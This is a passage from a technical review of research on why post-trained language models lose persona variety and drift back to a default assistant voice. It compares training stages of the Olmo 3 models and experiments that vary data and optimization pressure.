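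| RL-Zero | None | None | Separate RLVR runs on mathematics, code, precise instructions and a general mix |

Because Instruct starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, every Instruct checkpoint has trained on both SFT datasets.

### Where variety disappears

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base, three from Think, three from Instruct and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks ranged from summarizing news and writing code to telling stories and discussing contested values. The researchers assigned no persona. For each prompt, they removed any reasoning traces and measured the average embedding distance between 16 final answers.

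The table gives the changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct compares its SFT checkpoint with the base model. But Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, so the stage raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base level. DPO then cut it to 39 per cent, and reinforcement learning to 34.

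This rise is the study's best evidence that the training data affect variety. SFT on replies from two teachers removed most of the variety, and SFT on replies from more sources restored some of it. If SFT narrowed a model regardless of the data, the second round should have narrowed it again. The rise fits the finding of Skobelev and colleagues that SFT moves a model's variety toward that of its training data, whether the model starts above or below that level.

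Karouzos and colleagues argue more broadly that training data helps determine where variety is lost. Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods, but Think lost its variety at SFT and Instruct lost much of its own at DPO, so the method alone can't explain where the loss occurs. They attribute Think's early loss to the similarity of the two teachers' replies, partly because the loss affected all 15 tasks.

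The branches also differ in format, since Think reasons at length before it answers. To test whether this reasoning made its answers alike, the researchers started each Think reply with an empty reasoning trace, so that the model answered at once. Accuracy fell by 18 per cent on grade-school mathematics and 32 per cent on geometry, but the answers became no more varied on most tasks. The main exception was story prompts, where the average distance rose by 0.046, compared with a gap of 0.34 between the base model and finished Think. The narrowing must therefore be in the weights. The test can't show whether training on long reasoning traces contributed to it, because the same SFT run taught the model both the traces and the answers.

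Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. Where a program could check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among the correct ones alone. On IFEval, the test of precise instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained, but on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, less than 10 per cent did.

Removing mistakes can't explain the loss of diversity on questions that have no right answer, where a speaker's voice and views matter most. Think lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values. Even so, a classifier that checks whether texts contradict each other found more contradiction than agreement among Think's replies, but not among Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different opinions or incoherence.

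The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity, although they were trained with no KL penalty. This counts against a crude version of the optimization explanation, under which they might have been expected to narrow the most. Think's reinforcement learning stage, which also had no penalty, added a little diversity. The kind of reward made some difference. The model rewarded for following precise instructions kept 99 per cent, and those rewarded for working code kept 88.

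RL-Zero doesn't contradict the more careful version of the explanation, because checking mathematical answers gives equal reward to two voices that are right equally often. RL-Zero also changed little in other respects. A judge model chose its stories over the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97 per cent for Think and Instruct. RL-Zero is therefore a poor test of what strong optimization pressure does when the reward favours one voice.

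Karouzos and colleagues write in their abstract that data composition determines the collapse, but in their discussion they limit the claim to when and how sharply a model loses variety, not how much it has left at the end. Instruct entered DPO with far more variety than Think but finished with slightly less. If broader SFT data gave lasting protection, Instruct should have finished well ahead. The researchers suspect that raising the final level would require changing the training algorithm.

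Defenders of the data explanation can reply that neither branch tested their remedy. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both answer as assistants unless told otherwise, so both SFT datasets are probably one-voice data, regardless of how many models wrote the replies. If so, both branches should end up with a similarly narrow voice. But then the number of teachers, which the study recommends increasing, may have little to do with reversion.

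### The stance of the model's advice

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, measured something closer to voice: how a model approaches people who bring it personal problems. A judge model scored each reply on whether it comforts or challenges the person, and on whether it supports the person's own judgement and a realistic view of the situation. Together, the two scores sort replies into five "advisory personas":

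| Advisory persona | Typical reply |
|---|---|
| Healer | Comforts, and supports the person's judgement |
| Stoic | Challenges, and supports the person's judgement |
| Technician | Gives neutral, practical help |
| Enabler | Comforts without helping the person to think |
| Doomer | Challenges without offering a way forward |

These are stances within a single reply, not characters with names and histories. The researchers gave 1,652 situations to the 7-billion-parameter base model and the three Instruct checkpoints, without asking for any particular stance. Three judge models then classified those replies and human-written replies to the same situations.

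The Healer share rose from the base model to the finished model under every judge. SFT produced the larger increase under GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma-4-31B, and DPO did under Qwen3.5-27B. But the judges gave different results on whether the model's range of stances narrowed. The effective number of personas, which runs from 1 to 5, fell from 3.73 to 2.33 under GPT-5.4-nano but rose from 2.48 to 3.01 under Gemma and from 2.72 to 3.05 under Qwen. Gemma and Qwen classed most of the base model's replies as Enabler, so a larger Healer share made their mix of labels more even.

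Most of this disagreement comes from the score for supporting a person's judgement. In a separate check on about 4,600 replies, GPT-5.4-nano agreed only weakly with each of the other two judges on that score, with a weighted kappa of about 0.23. On comfort and challenge, the kappa was about 0.7 for every pair of judges. The combined Stoic and Doomer share doesn't depend on the judgement score, because those two classes together contain exactly the replies that a judge scored as challenging.

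| Judge | Share of replies | Base | SFT | DPO | Final | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Healer | 26.9% | 70.2% | 78.2% | 74.0% | 42.3% |
| | Challenging | 10.5% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Healer | 4.4% | 27.0% | 43.0% | 37.2% | 27.1% |
| | Challenging | 7.8% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Healer | 5.5% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 40.3% | 29.0% |
| | Challenging | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 40.4% |

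The judges nearly agree about challenging replies. The base model challenged people in about one reply in ten and the SFT checkpoint in about one in fifty, and the rate did not fall further in later stages. Since most of Brannock's replies would count as challenging, the style closest to his had largely disappeared from the model's default behavior by the end of SFT. DPO mainly turned Enabler replies into Healer ones, which changed the kind of comfort the model offered more than the amount.

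The base model was already much gentler than the people, who challenged the writer in about four replies out of ten. This somewhat supports the view that the assistant's manner comes partly from pretraining, but the comparison is uneven. About half of the situations came from Reddit, some of them from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, which invites blunt replies. The base model's prompt contained an instruction to give advice, then a "Question" and "Answer" layout, which may suggest a courteous advice column. Its midtraining also included instruction data.

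The later checkpoints used a chat format, so the step from base to SFT includes a change of format as well as training. It also covers two rounds of SFT, first Think's and then Instruct's. Kumar and colleagues did not test Think's SFT checkpoint, so the loss of challenging replies could have happened in either round.

Together with the diversity results, these figures show that a diversity score reveals little about voice. Instruct's SFT checkpoint had recovered much of the variety that Think's SFT checkpoint had lost, yet it almost never challenged anyone. DPO then removed 23 points of diversity without making challenging replies any rarer. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but a developer who tracked only diversity would have thought that Instruct's SFT data were widening the model's range.

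Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the finished Instruct model could take a stance on request. They described the human reply's stance in the prompt and sampled many replies to each situation. In the 29 situations where the person had challenged constructively, this raised the chance that at least one of six replies did the same from 15 to 32 per cent, so asking helped but usually wasn't enough. They tested only the finished model, so we can't tell whether requests worked better before DPO. They also trained models to vary their stance, but that is evidence about persona-varied data rather than about training stages.

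### Changes that appear at DPO

Other properties of the assistant changed later than its manner did. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added trait directions from the base model to the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct checkpoints and had a judge score how strongly each trait then appeared. SFT weakened the effect only for impoliteness, which they attribute to the polite tone of the example replies. The effects for evil and sycophancy did not fall until DPO, which introduced preferences against harmful content, and RLVR reduced them only slightly more.

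For Brannock, though, impoliteness matters more than evil, and it weakened at SFT. That matches the loss of challenging advice, but both measurements come from the same training run, so neither replicates the other. The test also involved artificially pushing the model toward each trait, so it shows how readily the model expresses rudeness when pushed, not how long it would keep up a rude character a user described.

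Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, looked for the assistant's preferences in the model's predictions of what a user will say. In each test, a user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request, one harmless and one harmful. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result, and Nguyen measured the probabilities the model gave to "heads" and "tails". A neutral predictor should treat the coin as fair. The 400 items varied the order of the tasks and which side of the coin stood for each, so that a preference for the word "heads" would cancel out.

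Base models mostly treated the coin as fair, but many post-trained models gave the harmless task a higher probability. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for instance, the average gap between the two probabilities was 0.66, so the harmless task got about 83 per cent.

In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct branch of Olmo, this bias was absent after SFT and appeared abruptly at DPO. It did not appear at any stage in the Think branch, which also went through DPO. Nguyen attributes the difference to Instruct's preference pairs comparing ways of behaving as a chat assistant, while Think's compare strong and weak reasoning.

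If that is right, neither DPO nor conversational data was enough alone to produce the bias, since it did not appear after SFT on chat replies or after DPO on reasoning pairs. We would expect this pattern if the effects of optimization and data multiply. However, the two branches also started DPO from different SFT checkpoints, and the preference concerned harmful tasks, not voice.

The finding matters for reversion because if the assistant's preferences affect what the model expects from a user, they could plausibly also affect what it writes when playing a mechanic. Danilov and colleagues did find that assigned personas keep some of the assistant's features. Nguyen also cites two studies of 32-billion-parameter Olmo models that found similar timing. In one, DPO was the first stage at which the model could notice concepts that researchers had injected into its activations. In the other, the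 model could recognise its own writing from SFT onward, but only in the assistant's turns until DPO.

The only stage-by-stage scores for persona prompts come from an appendix to *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026). *AntiPaSTO* presents a method for making a model more or less honest by training a small adjustment to its weights. Clark tested this method on moral dilemmas, along with the simpler approach of telling the model to be an honest or a dishonest person. The score rises when answers change in the intended direction, and falls when they change the wrong way or when answers to unrelated questions, such as a favourite colour, change. For comparison, the trained adjustment scored 31.2 on Gemma 3 1B.

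| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Trained adjustment | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.6 | 0 |
| Instruct, final | 0.3 | 0 |
| Think, after SFT | 4.2 | 0 |
| Think, after DPO | 1.2 | 0 |
| Think, final | 6.4 | 0 |

The decline in the trained adjustment's scores in the Instruct branch is too small to support Clark's interpretation that safety-focused training makes a model harder to steer. Repeating the method with a different random seed typically changes its score by 5 to 7 points, as much as the whole range in the Olmo results. Clark gives no error bars for those results. With default settings, the method also often fails on models above 4 billion parameters.

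The persona prompts involve no training, so that source of noise doesn't affect them, and they are more directly relevant to this report. After Instruct's SFT stage, 15.2 per cent of the relevant answers changed as intended and 5.3 per cent changed the wrong way. After DPO, the figures were 3.3 and 7.4 per cent. The model partly followed persona instructions after SFT but no longer did after DPO, which is consistent with a loss of steerability at DPO.

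But this result covers only one pair of personas and one set of dilemmas, and safety training directly opposes dishonesty but not gruffness. The score is also zero whenever wrong changes equal or outnumber intended ones, so checkpoints that score zero may still differ. Persona prompts also failed almost completely on some models other than Olmo, scoring 0.6 on Gemma 3 4B and 0 on Qwen3 0.6B, though they scored 17.2 on Gemma 3 12B and 19.9 on Llama 3.1 8B.

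### Why a stage is not a cause

Olmo 3's training stages changed more than one thing at a time, so the order of events doesn't establish that SFT sets the manner and DPO sets the values, or that one of the two causes reversion.

Instruct's recovery at SFT is hard to attribute to one cause. Karouzos and colleagues link it to the broader range of data sources, but they acknowledge that it also reflects the effects of retraining an already collapsed model. A large new dataset of almost any kind might weaken habits learned from the previous one. Training the base model directly on Instruct's SFT data would show how much variety the model keeps when it hasn't already collapsed.

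The teachers differ in kind as well as in number. Both of Think's teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, are reasoning models that write long traces. Instruct's sources include three ordinary chat models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which share a developer and may well share a house style. Instruct's data also contain examples of calling software tools. So the comparison can't show that adding teachers increases variety, since moving away from reasoning models or changing the tasks might have increased it instead.

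The training objective and the source of the replies both change at the DPO stage, so their effects are hard to separate. Nguyen's comparison of two DPO stages avoids part of this problem because both use the same method. But the two stages start from different checkpoints, which matters because a stage can only remove what earlier training has left.

Different starting points could explain why diversity fell more in Instruct than in Think during DPO. Suppose that no version of Olmo could fall below 33 per cent of the base model's diversity, and that DPO removes 80 per cent of whatever lies above that floor. Think would then fall from 38 to 34 per cent and Instruct from 62 to 39, which matches the measured values. This is not evidence that such a floor exists, because the two assumed numbers were chosen to fit two results. But it shows that the larger drop in Instruct need not mean that its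 preference data were narrower or that its DPO stage applied stronger optimization.

The strength of optimization also varies across stages. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation of models, describes a similar search for SFT and DPO, with settings for the largest model chosen separately from those for the smaller ones. Developers choose these settings for performance, so two checkpoints with the same label may have been optimized with quite different strength. That makes it harder to attribute a difference between Think and Instruct to their data alone.

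Sampling settings also affect the size of the losses. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which makes comparisons fair but is lower than the 1.0 recommended for the base model. A lower temperature favours a model's most likely words, so the base model probably appeared less varied than it would in normal use, and post-training may reduce variety more than the table suggests.

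Despite these confounds, the checkpoints rule out some simple claims. Instruct's SFT stage increased variety, so SFT does not always reduce it. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty does not always destroy variety either. Think went through DPO without extending the assistant's preferences to the user's turn, so DPO is not enough to cause that. A single training run can provide a counterexample to a general rule even when it can't identify a cause.

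The releases also include a few pairs of models that nearly isolate the effect of optimization. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B had a longer run of reinforcement learning than its predecessor, and two of the RL-Zero models trained for more steps than their counterparts. The longer-trained code model gave more varied answers than the base model on HumanEval, even though its reward covered that task. This is only one model, however, and the result measures only variety in code. Giving both versions of Think the same role-play test would be more informative, since they differ mainly in the length of the final stage.

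These stage results all come from the Olmo 3 family, in which every branch shares the same base model. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 went through the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR. The OLMo 2 report compares the stages on benchmarks and finds that RLVR improved the scores, but benchmarks measure skill rather than voice. If the tests run on Olmo 3 also showed manner changing at SFT and persona prompts failing at DPO in those models, the pattern would be less likely to be specific to Olmo 3's training recipe.

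The most useful missing measurement is how soon each of the three Instruct checkpoints reverts to the default persona. Researchers could test this with the dialogues that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used, adding a no-persona baseline for each checkpoint. The longest dialogues ran to at least 60,000 tokens, close to or beyond the 65,000 that Olmo 3 supports. Much shorter ones would be enough, because characters in the practical dialogues had faded by the seventh round. If Brannock lasted thirty rounds after SFT and five after DPO, that would show that the loss happened during DPO. Finding out whether the preference pairs or the strength of training on them caused it would still require new runs that change one and keep the other fixed.

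## What more optimization does when the data are unchanged

Dierking and colleagues held the training data fixed and varied the optimization pressure. *Spectrum Tuning* had already reported that post-training can make models less steerable in three model families, but it compared released models, so it could not establish the cause. Dierking and colleagues trained their models on cultural values, so their experiments test the mechanism that the optimization explanation proposes, not reversion itself.

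The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. They cover six values from Geert Hofstede's comparisons of national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. A model learns to choose the detailed plan if it is trained toward predictability, and the open itinerary if it is trained toward flexibility.

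Dierking and colleagues held out every question about work or family and a third of the questions on the other five topics, leaving 1,417 for training and 1,536 for testing. They trained a separate copy of each model toward each side of each value, which gave twelve runs per setting. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

They then gave the models the two-sided steering test described earlier and two others. In the default test, the model answers the question with no value named. In the recognition test, the model is given a description of one side and only has to choose which of the two answers fits it. As in the steering test, it must get both sides right.

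### From 88 per cent to 1

Before training, Llama 3.1 could follow either side on 88 per cent of the held-out questions and recognise the answers for both sides on 76 per cent. After three passes of SFT over the training questions, it had almost entirely lost the ability to follow the opposing side, even on topics it had never trained on:

| Held-out questions | Default on the trained side | Recognition | Steerability |
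|---|---|---|---|
| New questions on trained topics | 100% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Work | 99% | 12% | 1% |
| Family | 99% | 11% | 1% |

The model had therefore learned a general preference rather than a list of answers. All twelve runs showed the same pattern, though steerability fell faster in those that trained the model against its original leaning.

Most of the loss came early. Steerability had fallen to 27 per cent after 48 updates, about a tenth of one pass through the data, and the default had shifted even sooner.

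The loss was much milder when the model answered in its own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7. In the table, a default score of 4 is balanced and 7 is wholly on the trained side. In the last column, 4 means the answer leaned neither way and 7 means it fully took the opposing side, as instructed.

| SFT updates | Steerability, multiple choice | Default, own words | Told to take the opposing side, own words |
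|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

After 1,314 updates, the model's prose still leaned toward the requested side. GPT-4.1 mini also kept most of its free-text steerability until the last two checkpoints. Since characters revert in prose, the free-text scores are the better guide to what this training would do to Brannock. On that evidence, he would become less convincing but would not disappear.

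The SFT runs can't distinguish the data explanation from the optimization explanation. Every training answer took the same side, so both predict this result equally well. A better test compares models trained on the same data for the same time but kept close to the starting model to different degrees.

### Loosening the tie to the starting model

Dierking and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-4.1 mini on the same preference pairs at inverse temperatures of 0.5, 2, 5 and 20. The model's default moved almost completely to the trained side at all four settings, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent at 0.5 and fell below 25 per cent at 20.

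This is the study's strongest evidence for the optimization explanation. The two models were trained on the same data and the same number of examples, and they had nearly the same default, but the one trained with the weaker tie was far less able to leave it. The result also suggests that a developer can give a model a firm default without making it hard to steer. Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration only once, though, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

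The RLHF runs covered a wider range of inverse temperatures, from 5 to 1,000, and their results were less regular. The share of multiple-choice questions on which Llama 3.1 chose the trained side by default rose from 52 per cent at 5 to 69 per cent at 20 and 90 per cent at 50. At higher settings it stayed between 86 and 96 per cent. Steerability fell over training at every setting, and fell faster at higher ones.

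In the reweighting formula, the effect of optimization depends on the inverse temperature multiplied by the reward gap, and two of the runs allow a rough check of this. Llama 3.1 initially favoured equality over hierarchy and quality of life over competition. The reward model for hierarchy scored the hierarchical answer higher by a median of 0.42, while the gap for competition was only 0.08. The hierarchy run first switched sides at an inverse temperature of 50, which gives a product of 21, and the competition run at 200, which gives 16. Neither run had switched at the next lower settings, 20 and 100, where the products are 8.4 and 8.

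The match is encouraging, but it rests on two runs, and the competition run was back on its original side at 1,000, which the formula does not predict. A product of 8 multiplies the odds by about 3,000, so the original preference would have to be stronger than 3,000 to 1 to remain at the optimum. Xiao and colleagues found that whole sentences can differ that much in probability, but it's also possible that training stopped short of the optimum.

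In free text, the default still rose with the inverse temperature, from 4.42 at 5 to 6.16 at 1,000. But steerability, averaged over instructions to take either side, fell as training went on, not as the inverse temperature rose. After 48 updates, every run was still between 5.96 and 6.17, close to the starting value of 6.28. By the end, the runs at 10 and 20 had dropped to 4.31 and 4.56, while the run at 1,000 was at 5.38. If a stronger tie to the starting model protected steerability, the runs at 10 and 20 should have stayed higher than the run at 1,000.

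One likely reason is that the penalty in these runs constrained the model very little. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the two listed answers to add up to 1 and applied the KL penalty only to the balance between them, so the model could change in every other way without penalty. Before training, Llama 3.1 put over 90 per cent of its next-token probability on the letters A and B when asked to choose between them. At the end of the runs at an inverse temperature of 10, it put only 13 per cent there, and the judge accepted only 69 per cent of its free-text answers as real attempts at the question. The model had not stayed close to its starting point, even though the inverse temperature suggests weak pressure. Ordinary RLHF applies the penalty to whole replies, so these runs provide little evidence about whether a larger KL coefficient would protect a persona there.

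The small share of probability on the letters is also a reason to be cautious about the multiple-choice results for RLHF. The SFT results are more reliable, because steerability was at most 0.9 per cent in the six runs whose final models still put at least 80 per cent of their probability on the two letters.

### When the labels disagree

For RLHF, Dierking and colleagues also varied the data. They flipped the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 per cent of the training questions, fitted new reward models to these labels, and repeated the runs at the same inverse temperatures. At the two ends of the range, the default was on the trained side for these shares of the held-out questions:

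| Labels favouring the trained side | Inverse temperature 5 | Inverse temperature 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

Under strong optimization, a 25 per cent minority did not meaningfully reduce the collapse. The reward models still scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, so the training signal was almost the same as with unanimous labels. A 45 per cent minority did reduce the collapse, though the default still gave the majority's answer more often than it appeared in the labels.

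The first and last rows come close to the four kinds of training set out at the start, with an even split as the starting point. One-sided labels under weak pressure moved the default by 2 points, nearly even labels under strong pressure moved it by 20, and one-sided labels under strong pressure moved it by 42. Pressure thus had about twice the effect on one-sided labels as on nearly even ones, roughly as expected if the two causes multiply. The exact ratio means little, because the differences among the three results at an inverse temperature of 5 are probably mostly noise.

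A 45 per cent minority may have appeared to protect against collapse in large part because the reward models were poorly fitted. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that had learned a 55 to 45 split exactly would have a gap of ln(55/45), or 0.20. The fitted models had median gaps of 0.01 or less, after only six or seven optimization steps each. A gap of 0.20 is as large as those of some reward models trained on unanimous labels, so a better-fitted model might have led to nearly full collapse at an inverse temperature of 1,000. That would agree with Xiao and colleagues' argument that strong optimization turns a bare majority into near unanimity.

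These percentages describe the default, and a more balanced default is not necessarily easier to steer. Flipped labels also differ from persona-varied data because they attach opposite answers to similar neutral questions without indicating who would give each answer. A model can learn from them to be less certain, but not to change sides when the prompt changes. The equivalent for Brannock would be a dataset in which some replies sound like a mechanic at random, whether or not the prompt asked for one.

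### Can't or won't

A model that doesn't follow an instruction to take the opposing side may be unable to identify the answer that side calls for (a "can't" failure), or it may be able to identify that answer but give the other one (a "won't" failure). The recognition test is meant to distinguish the two. Its prompt differs from the steering prompt only in the task, so if the model identifies the right answers in the recognition test but doesn't give them when told to, the failure is a "won't" failure.

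Most failures were of the "can't" kind. Recognition and steerability often fell at similar rates, and steering rarely succeeded on questions where recognition failed. On a smaller group of questions, recognition succeeded but steering failed.

The repair described earlier trained the final SFT versions of Llama 3.1 on recognition questions alone. It raised steerability on the held-out questions from 0.9 to 95 per cent and recognition from 11 to 94 per cent, and most of the gain had appeared after a small number of updates. The default stayed on the trained side for 90 per cent of questions overall. The share was at least 92 per cent in ten of the twelve runs, but it fell to 35 per cent in the run trained toward short-term orientation.

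The repair carried over to free text, although the recognition questions were all multiple choice. When told to take either side, the models scored 6.63, higher than before any training. That average covers only answers the judge accepted as valid, which were 87 per cent of all answers but 21 per cent in one run.

The speed of the repair suggests that the model had not lost its knowledge of the opposing view. It could still argue for that view in prose while failing to pick it from a list, so "can't" may be too strong a word. Perhaps SFT taught it to choose the trained answer whenever the two options appeared together, whatever the prompt asked, which would explain why it failed the recognition test.

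A replication with survey questions also weakens the link between recognition and steering. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 toward the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans on political questions. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. If losing recognition made models hard to steer, recognition should have fallen too. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66 per cent.

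The repair consisted of more training on different data. The recognition runs continued SFT at the same learning rate for about twice as many updates as the original runs, and steerability went up. In the new data, every pair of answers appeared with a description of each side, and the correct choice depended on the description, so a model could no longer do well by always choosing the same side. More steps can therefore restore steerability when the data reward reading the prompt, although they reduce it when the data reward ignoring the prompt.

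A similar fix for characters might train a model to tell which of two replies Brannock would give, without having it play him. It is uncertain whether this would help the model stay in character for thirty turns, because recognising a mechanic's reply is much easier than writing one after a long conversation about filters.

Dierking and colleagues also tried changing the objective. Their method, stance-distribution matching, adds a penalty when the mix of views in the model's replies departs from a mix the developer chose. In theory, this can stop a small reward gap from determining nearly all of the replies. In the earlier example, where graders favour the assistant by 0.05, a target of 80 per cent in character with a penalty weight of 1 would keep Brannock in character at least 79 per cent of the time at any inverse temperature. Without the penalty, that share falls to 3 per cent at an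 inverse temperature of 100.

In two trial runs, the researchers rewarded one value and set a target mix for another. The default on the rewarded value became one-sided, as usual, while the mix on the other value moved closer to its target. The practical version of this method matches the mix across all relevant prompts combined, so a model could meet an 80 per cent target by playing four of five characters perfectly and never playing the fifth. The trials measured the models' defaults, not their ability to follow instructions.

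### From values to characters

These tests measure whether a model can adopt a perspective, but not whether it can sustain one, as Brannock would have to. The training was also artificial, since no developer trains a chat model on a single value with every label on the same side. Dierking and colleagues present their set-up as a way to isolate one effect rather than as a model of real post-training.

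The loss they found was specific to the side that training opposed, and there are signs of the same pattern in role-play. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) compares training stages of an Olmo 3.1 model and adds to Clark's evidence of a change at DPO. Immoral characters scored 4.53 points below moral ones before DPO and 7.63 points below afterwards, largely because the model portrayed the immoral ones less faithfully. RLVR raised the scores of both groups but left a gap of 6.53 points. The data and the optimization pressure both changed between stages, so these comparisons can't separate their effects.

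*Extroversion or Introversion?* (2024) found that models given a personality through SFT kept it more reliably than prompted models when a later prompt asked for the opposite personality. The paper treats this as an advantage and calls it robustness, but for a user who wants the opposite personality, it is a loss of steerability.

Other experiments also hold the data fixed but measure outcomes less directly related to reversion. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares KL coefficients of 0.05 and 0.075 and finds more varied output with the larger one. This bears at most on how narrow the default is. *Value Drifts* (2025) trains Llama 3 models on the same artificial preference pairs with different algorithms. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, left the models' stances from SFT almost unchanged. DPO amplified the preferred stance where SFT had already favoured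 it, and otherwise shifted the models only partway toward it.

That seems to conflict with the near-total collapse in some of Dierking and colleagues' RLHF runs. The difference may come from sampling. PPO learns from the model's own replies, so it has few chances to reward a stance that SFT has made rare. Dierking and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the reward for both answers directly. If this is right, ordinary RLHF would change a model's voice more slowly than their runs did.

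*Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (Han, 2026) reports the closest test of the assistant's own habits. Han trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same 240 user messages with different example answers. One set of answers was proportionate to the question, and another added context and extra help to avoid saying too little. When users told the models to cover only the current request, the copy trained on proportionate answers averaged 22 Chinese characters per reply, and the copy trained on over-helpful answers averaged 40 (95 per cent interval for the difference, 8 to 32). The amount of training was the same, so the example answers made the habit of adding extra help harder to suppress.

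Han then gave the proportionate copy a second round of SFT on over-helpful answers, and its replies to the same instruction grew to 97 characters. Preference training toward minimal answers cut the over-helpful copy's replies from 40 characters to 13. As with the recognition repair, further training could strengthen or remove the over-helpful habit, depending on the data. Han measured length, not voice, but Brannock sounds like an assistant when he reverts largely because he adds unrequested lists and offers of further help.

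Reinforcement learning can make a persona last longer if the reward is for keeping it. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first tested models without extra training in dialogues of 10 to 300 lines. For Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model, as the dialogues grew longer, each model's replies became less consistent with its persona description but more consistent with one another. Reversion to the default voice would produce this pattern, but so would settling into any other voice.

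The researchers then trained models to stay consistent and tested them in dialogues of up to 60 lines. SFT worked well at first, but its effect faded as the dialogues grew longer, while PPO gave the most stable personas at every length. This fits the reweighting formula, since the reward here favoured the persona.

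## What persona-varied data do when the training method is unchanged

If one-voice data cause reversion, training the same model in the same way on many voices should reduce it. *PerMix-RLVR* reports the most controlled test of this so far. Every run trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already has a default persona, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The runs differed in training method (SFT or RLVR) and in whether each problem came with a persona. PersonaGym was then used to test how well the models could play characters that were not in their training data.

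### One model, two methods, 25 personas

In the persona runs, each problem came with one of 25 short system prompts, chosen at random. These training personas included a grandmother who calls the user "dearie", a conspiracy theorist and Harry Potter. The 16 test personas were all different from the training ones and included a kindergartener, a carpenter and a lawyer.

One SFT run taught the model to reproduce GSM8K's own short solutions. A second kept those solutions but put a persona in front of each problem. A third also included the persona, but used solutions that GPT-5-mini had rewritten in the persona's voice. The two RLVR runs, in which the model wrote eight replies to each problem, used the same settings and differed only in their prompts.

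The table gives scores from 1 to 5 on two PersonaGym tasks, which test whether the model stays true to the persona's attributes and whether it talks as the persona would.

| Training | Persona in prompt | Replies the model learned from | Persona consistency | Way of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| SFT | No | Plain solutions | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| SFT | Yes | Plain solutions | 2.88 | 2.41 |
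| SFT | Yes | Solutions in the persona's voice | 3.31 | 2.25 |
| RLVR | No | Its own, in its default voice | 3.06 | 2.13 |
| RLVR | Yes | Its own, answering as the persona | 3.41 | 2.44 |

Persona prompts raise the consistency score by 0.35 under either method, and RLVR scores 0.53 higher than SFT with or without them. Writing the solutions in the persona's voice raises the SFT score by a further 0.43. At face value, the training method and the data contribute separately to consistency.

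But in SFT on plain solutions, a persona prompt changes only the text before the reply. In RLVR the model writes the reply itself, so the prompt also changes the voice the model learns from. The SFT run with rewritten solutions is therefore the fairer comparison. In that comparison, persona-varied data add 0.78 under SFT and 0.35 under RLVR, which shrinks RLVR's lead over SFT from 0.53 to 0.10. Most of SFT's harm to role-play would then come from the voice of its examples, as the data explanation predicts.

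However, GSM8K's solutions are terse and not in the assistant's voice. Training on them damaged the model generally, lowering average accuracy on GSM8K itself from 83.5 to 75.8 per cent. That damage may explain some of the lost consistency. The RLVR run without personas is closer to ordinary one-voice training, because the model learned from its own default replies, and its consistency fell by only 0.13.

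The SFT run that paired persona prompts with plain solutions does not fit the data explanation well. Every reply in its training data ignored the persona, so fitting the data more closely should have made the model stay in character less often. The model did ignore the persona in a sample mathematics answer. It was told to be a kindergartener who had just learned numbers, but when asked for the distance between two points, it wrote out the formula and arrived at 3√13. Yet it scored higher on PersonaGym than the model trained without personas. It may have learned to ignore personas only on mathematical questions, or the gain may be noise.

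The other sample answers show that a success can be partial. The starting model spoke as a child for two sentences, saying that its teacher had taught it only the numbers 1 to 10, then switched to the assistant's voice and asked, "Can I help you with something else?" After RLVR with personas, the model still talked like a child, and it reached the right answer by having a friend explain how to simplify √117.

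### How far to trust the scores

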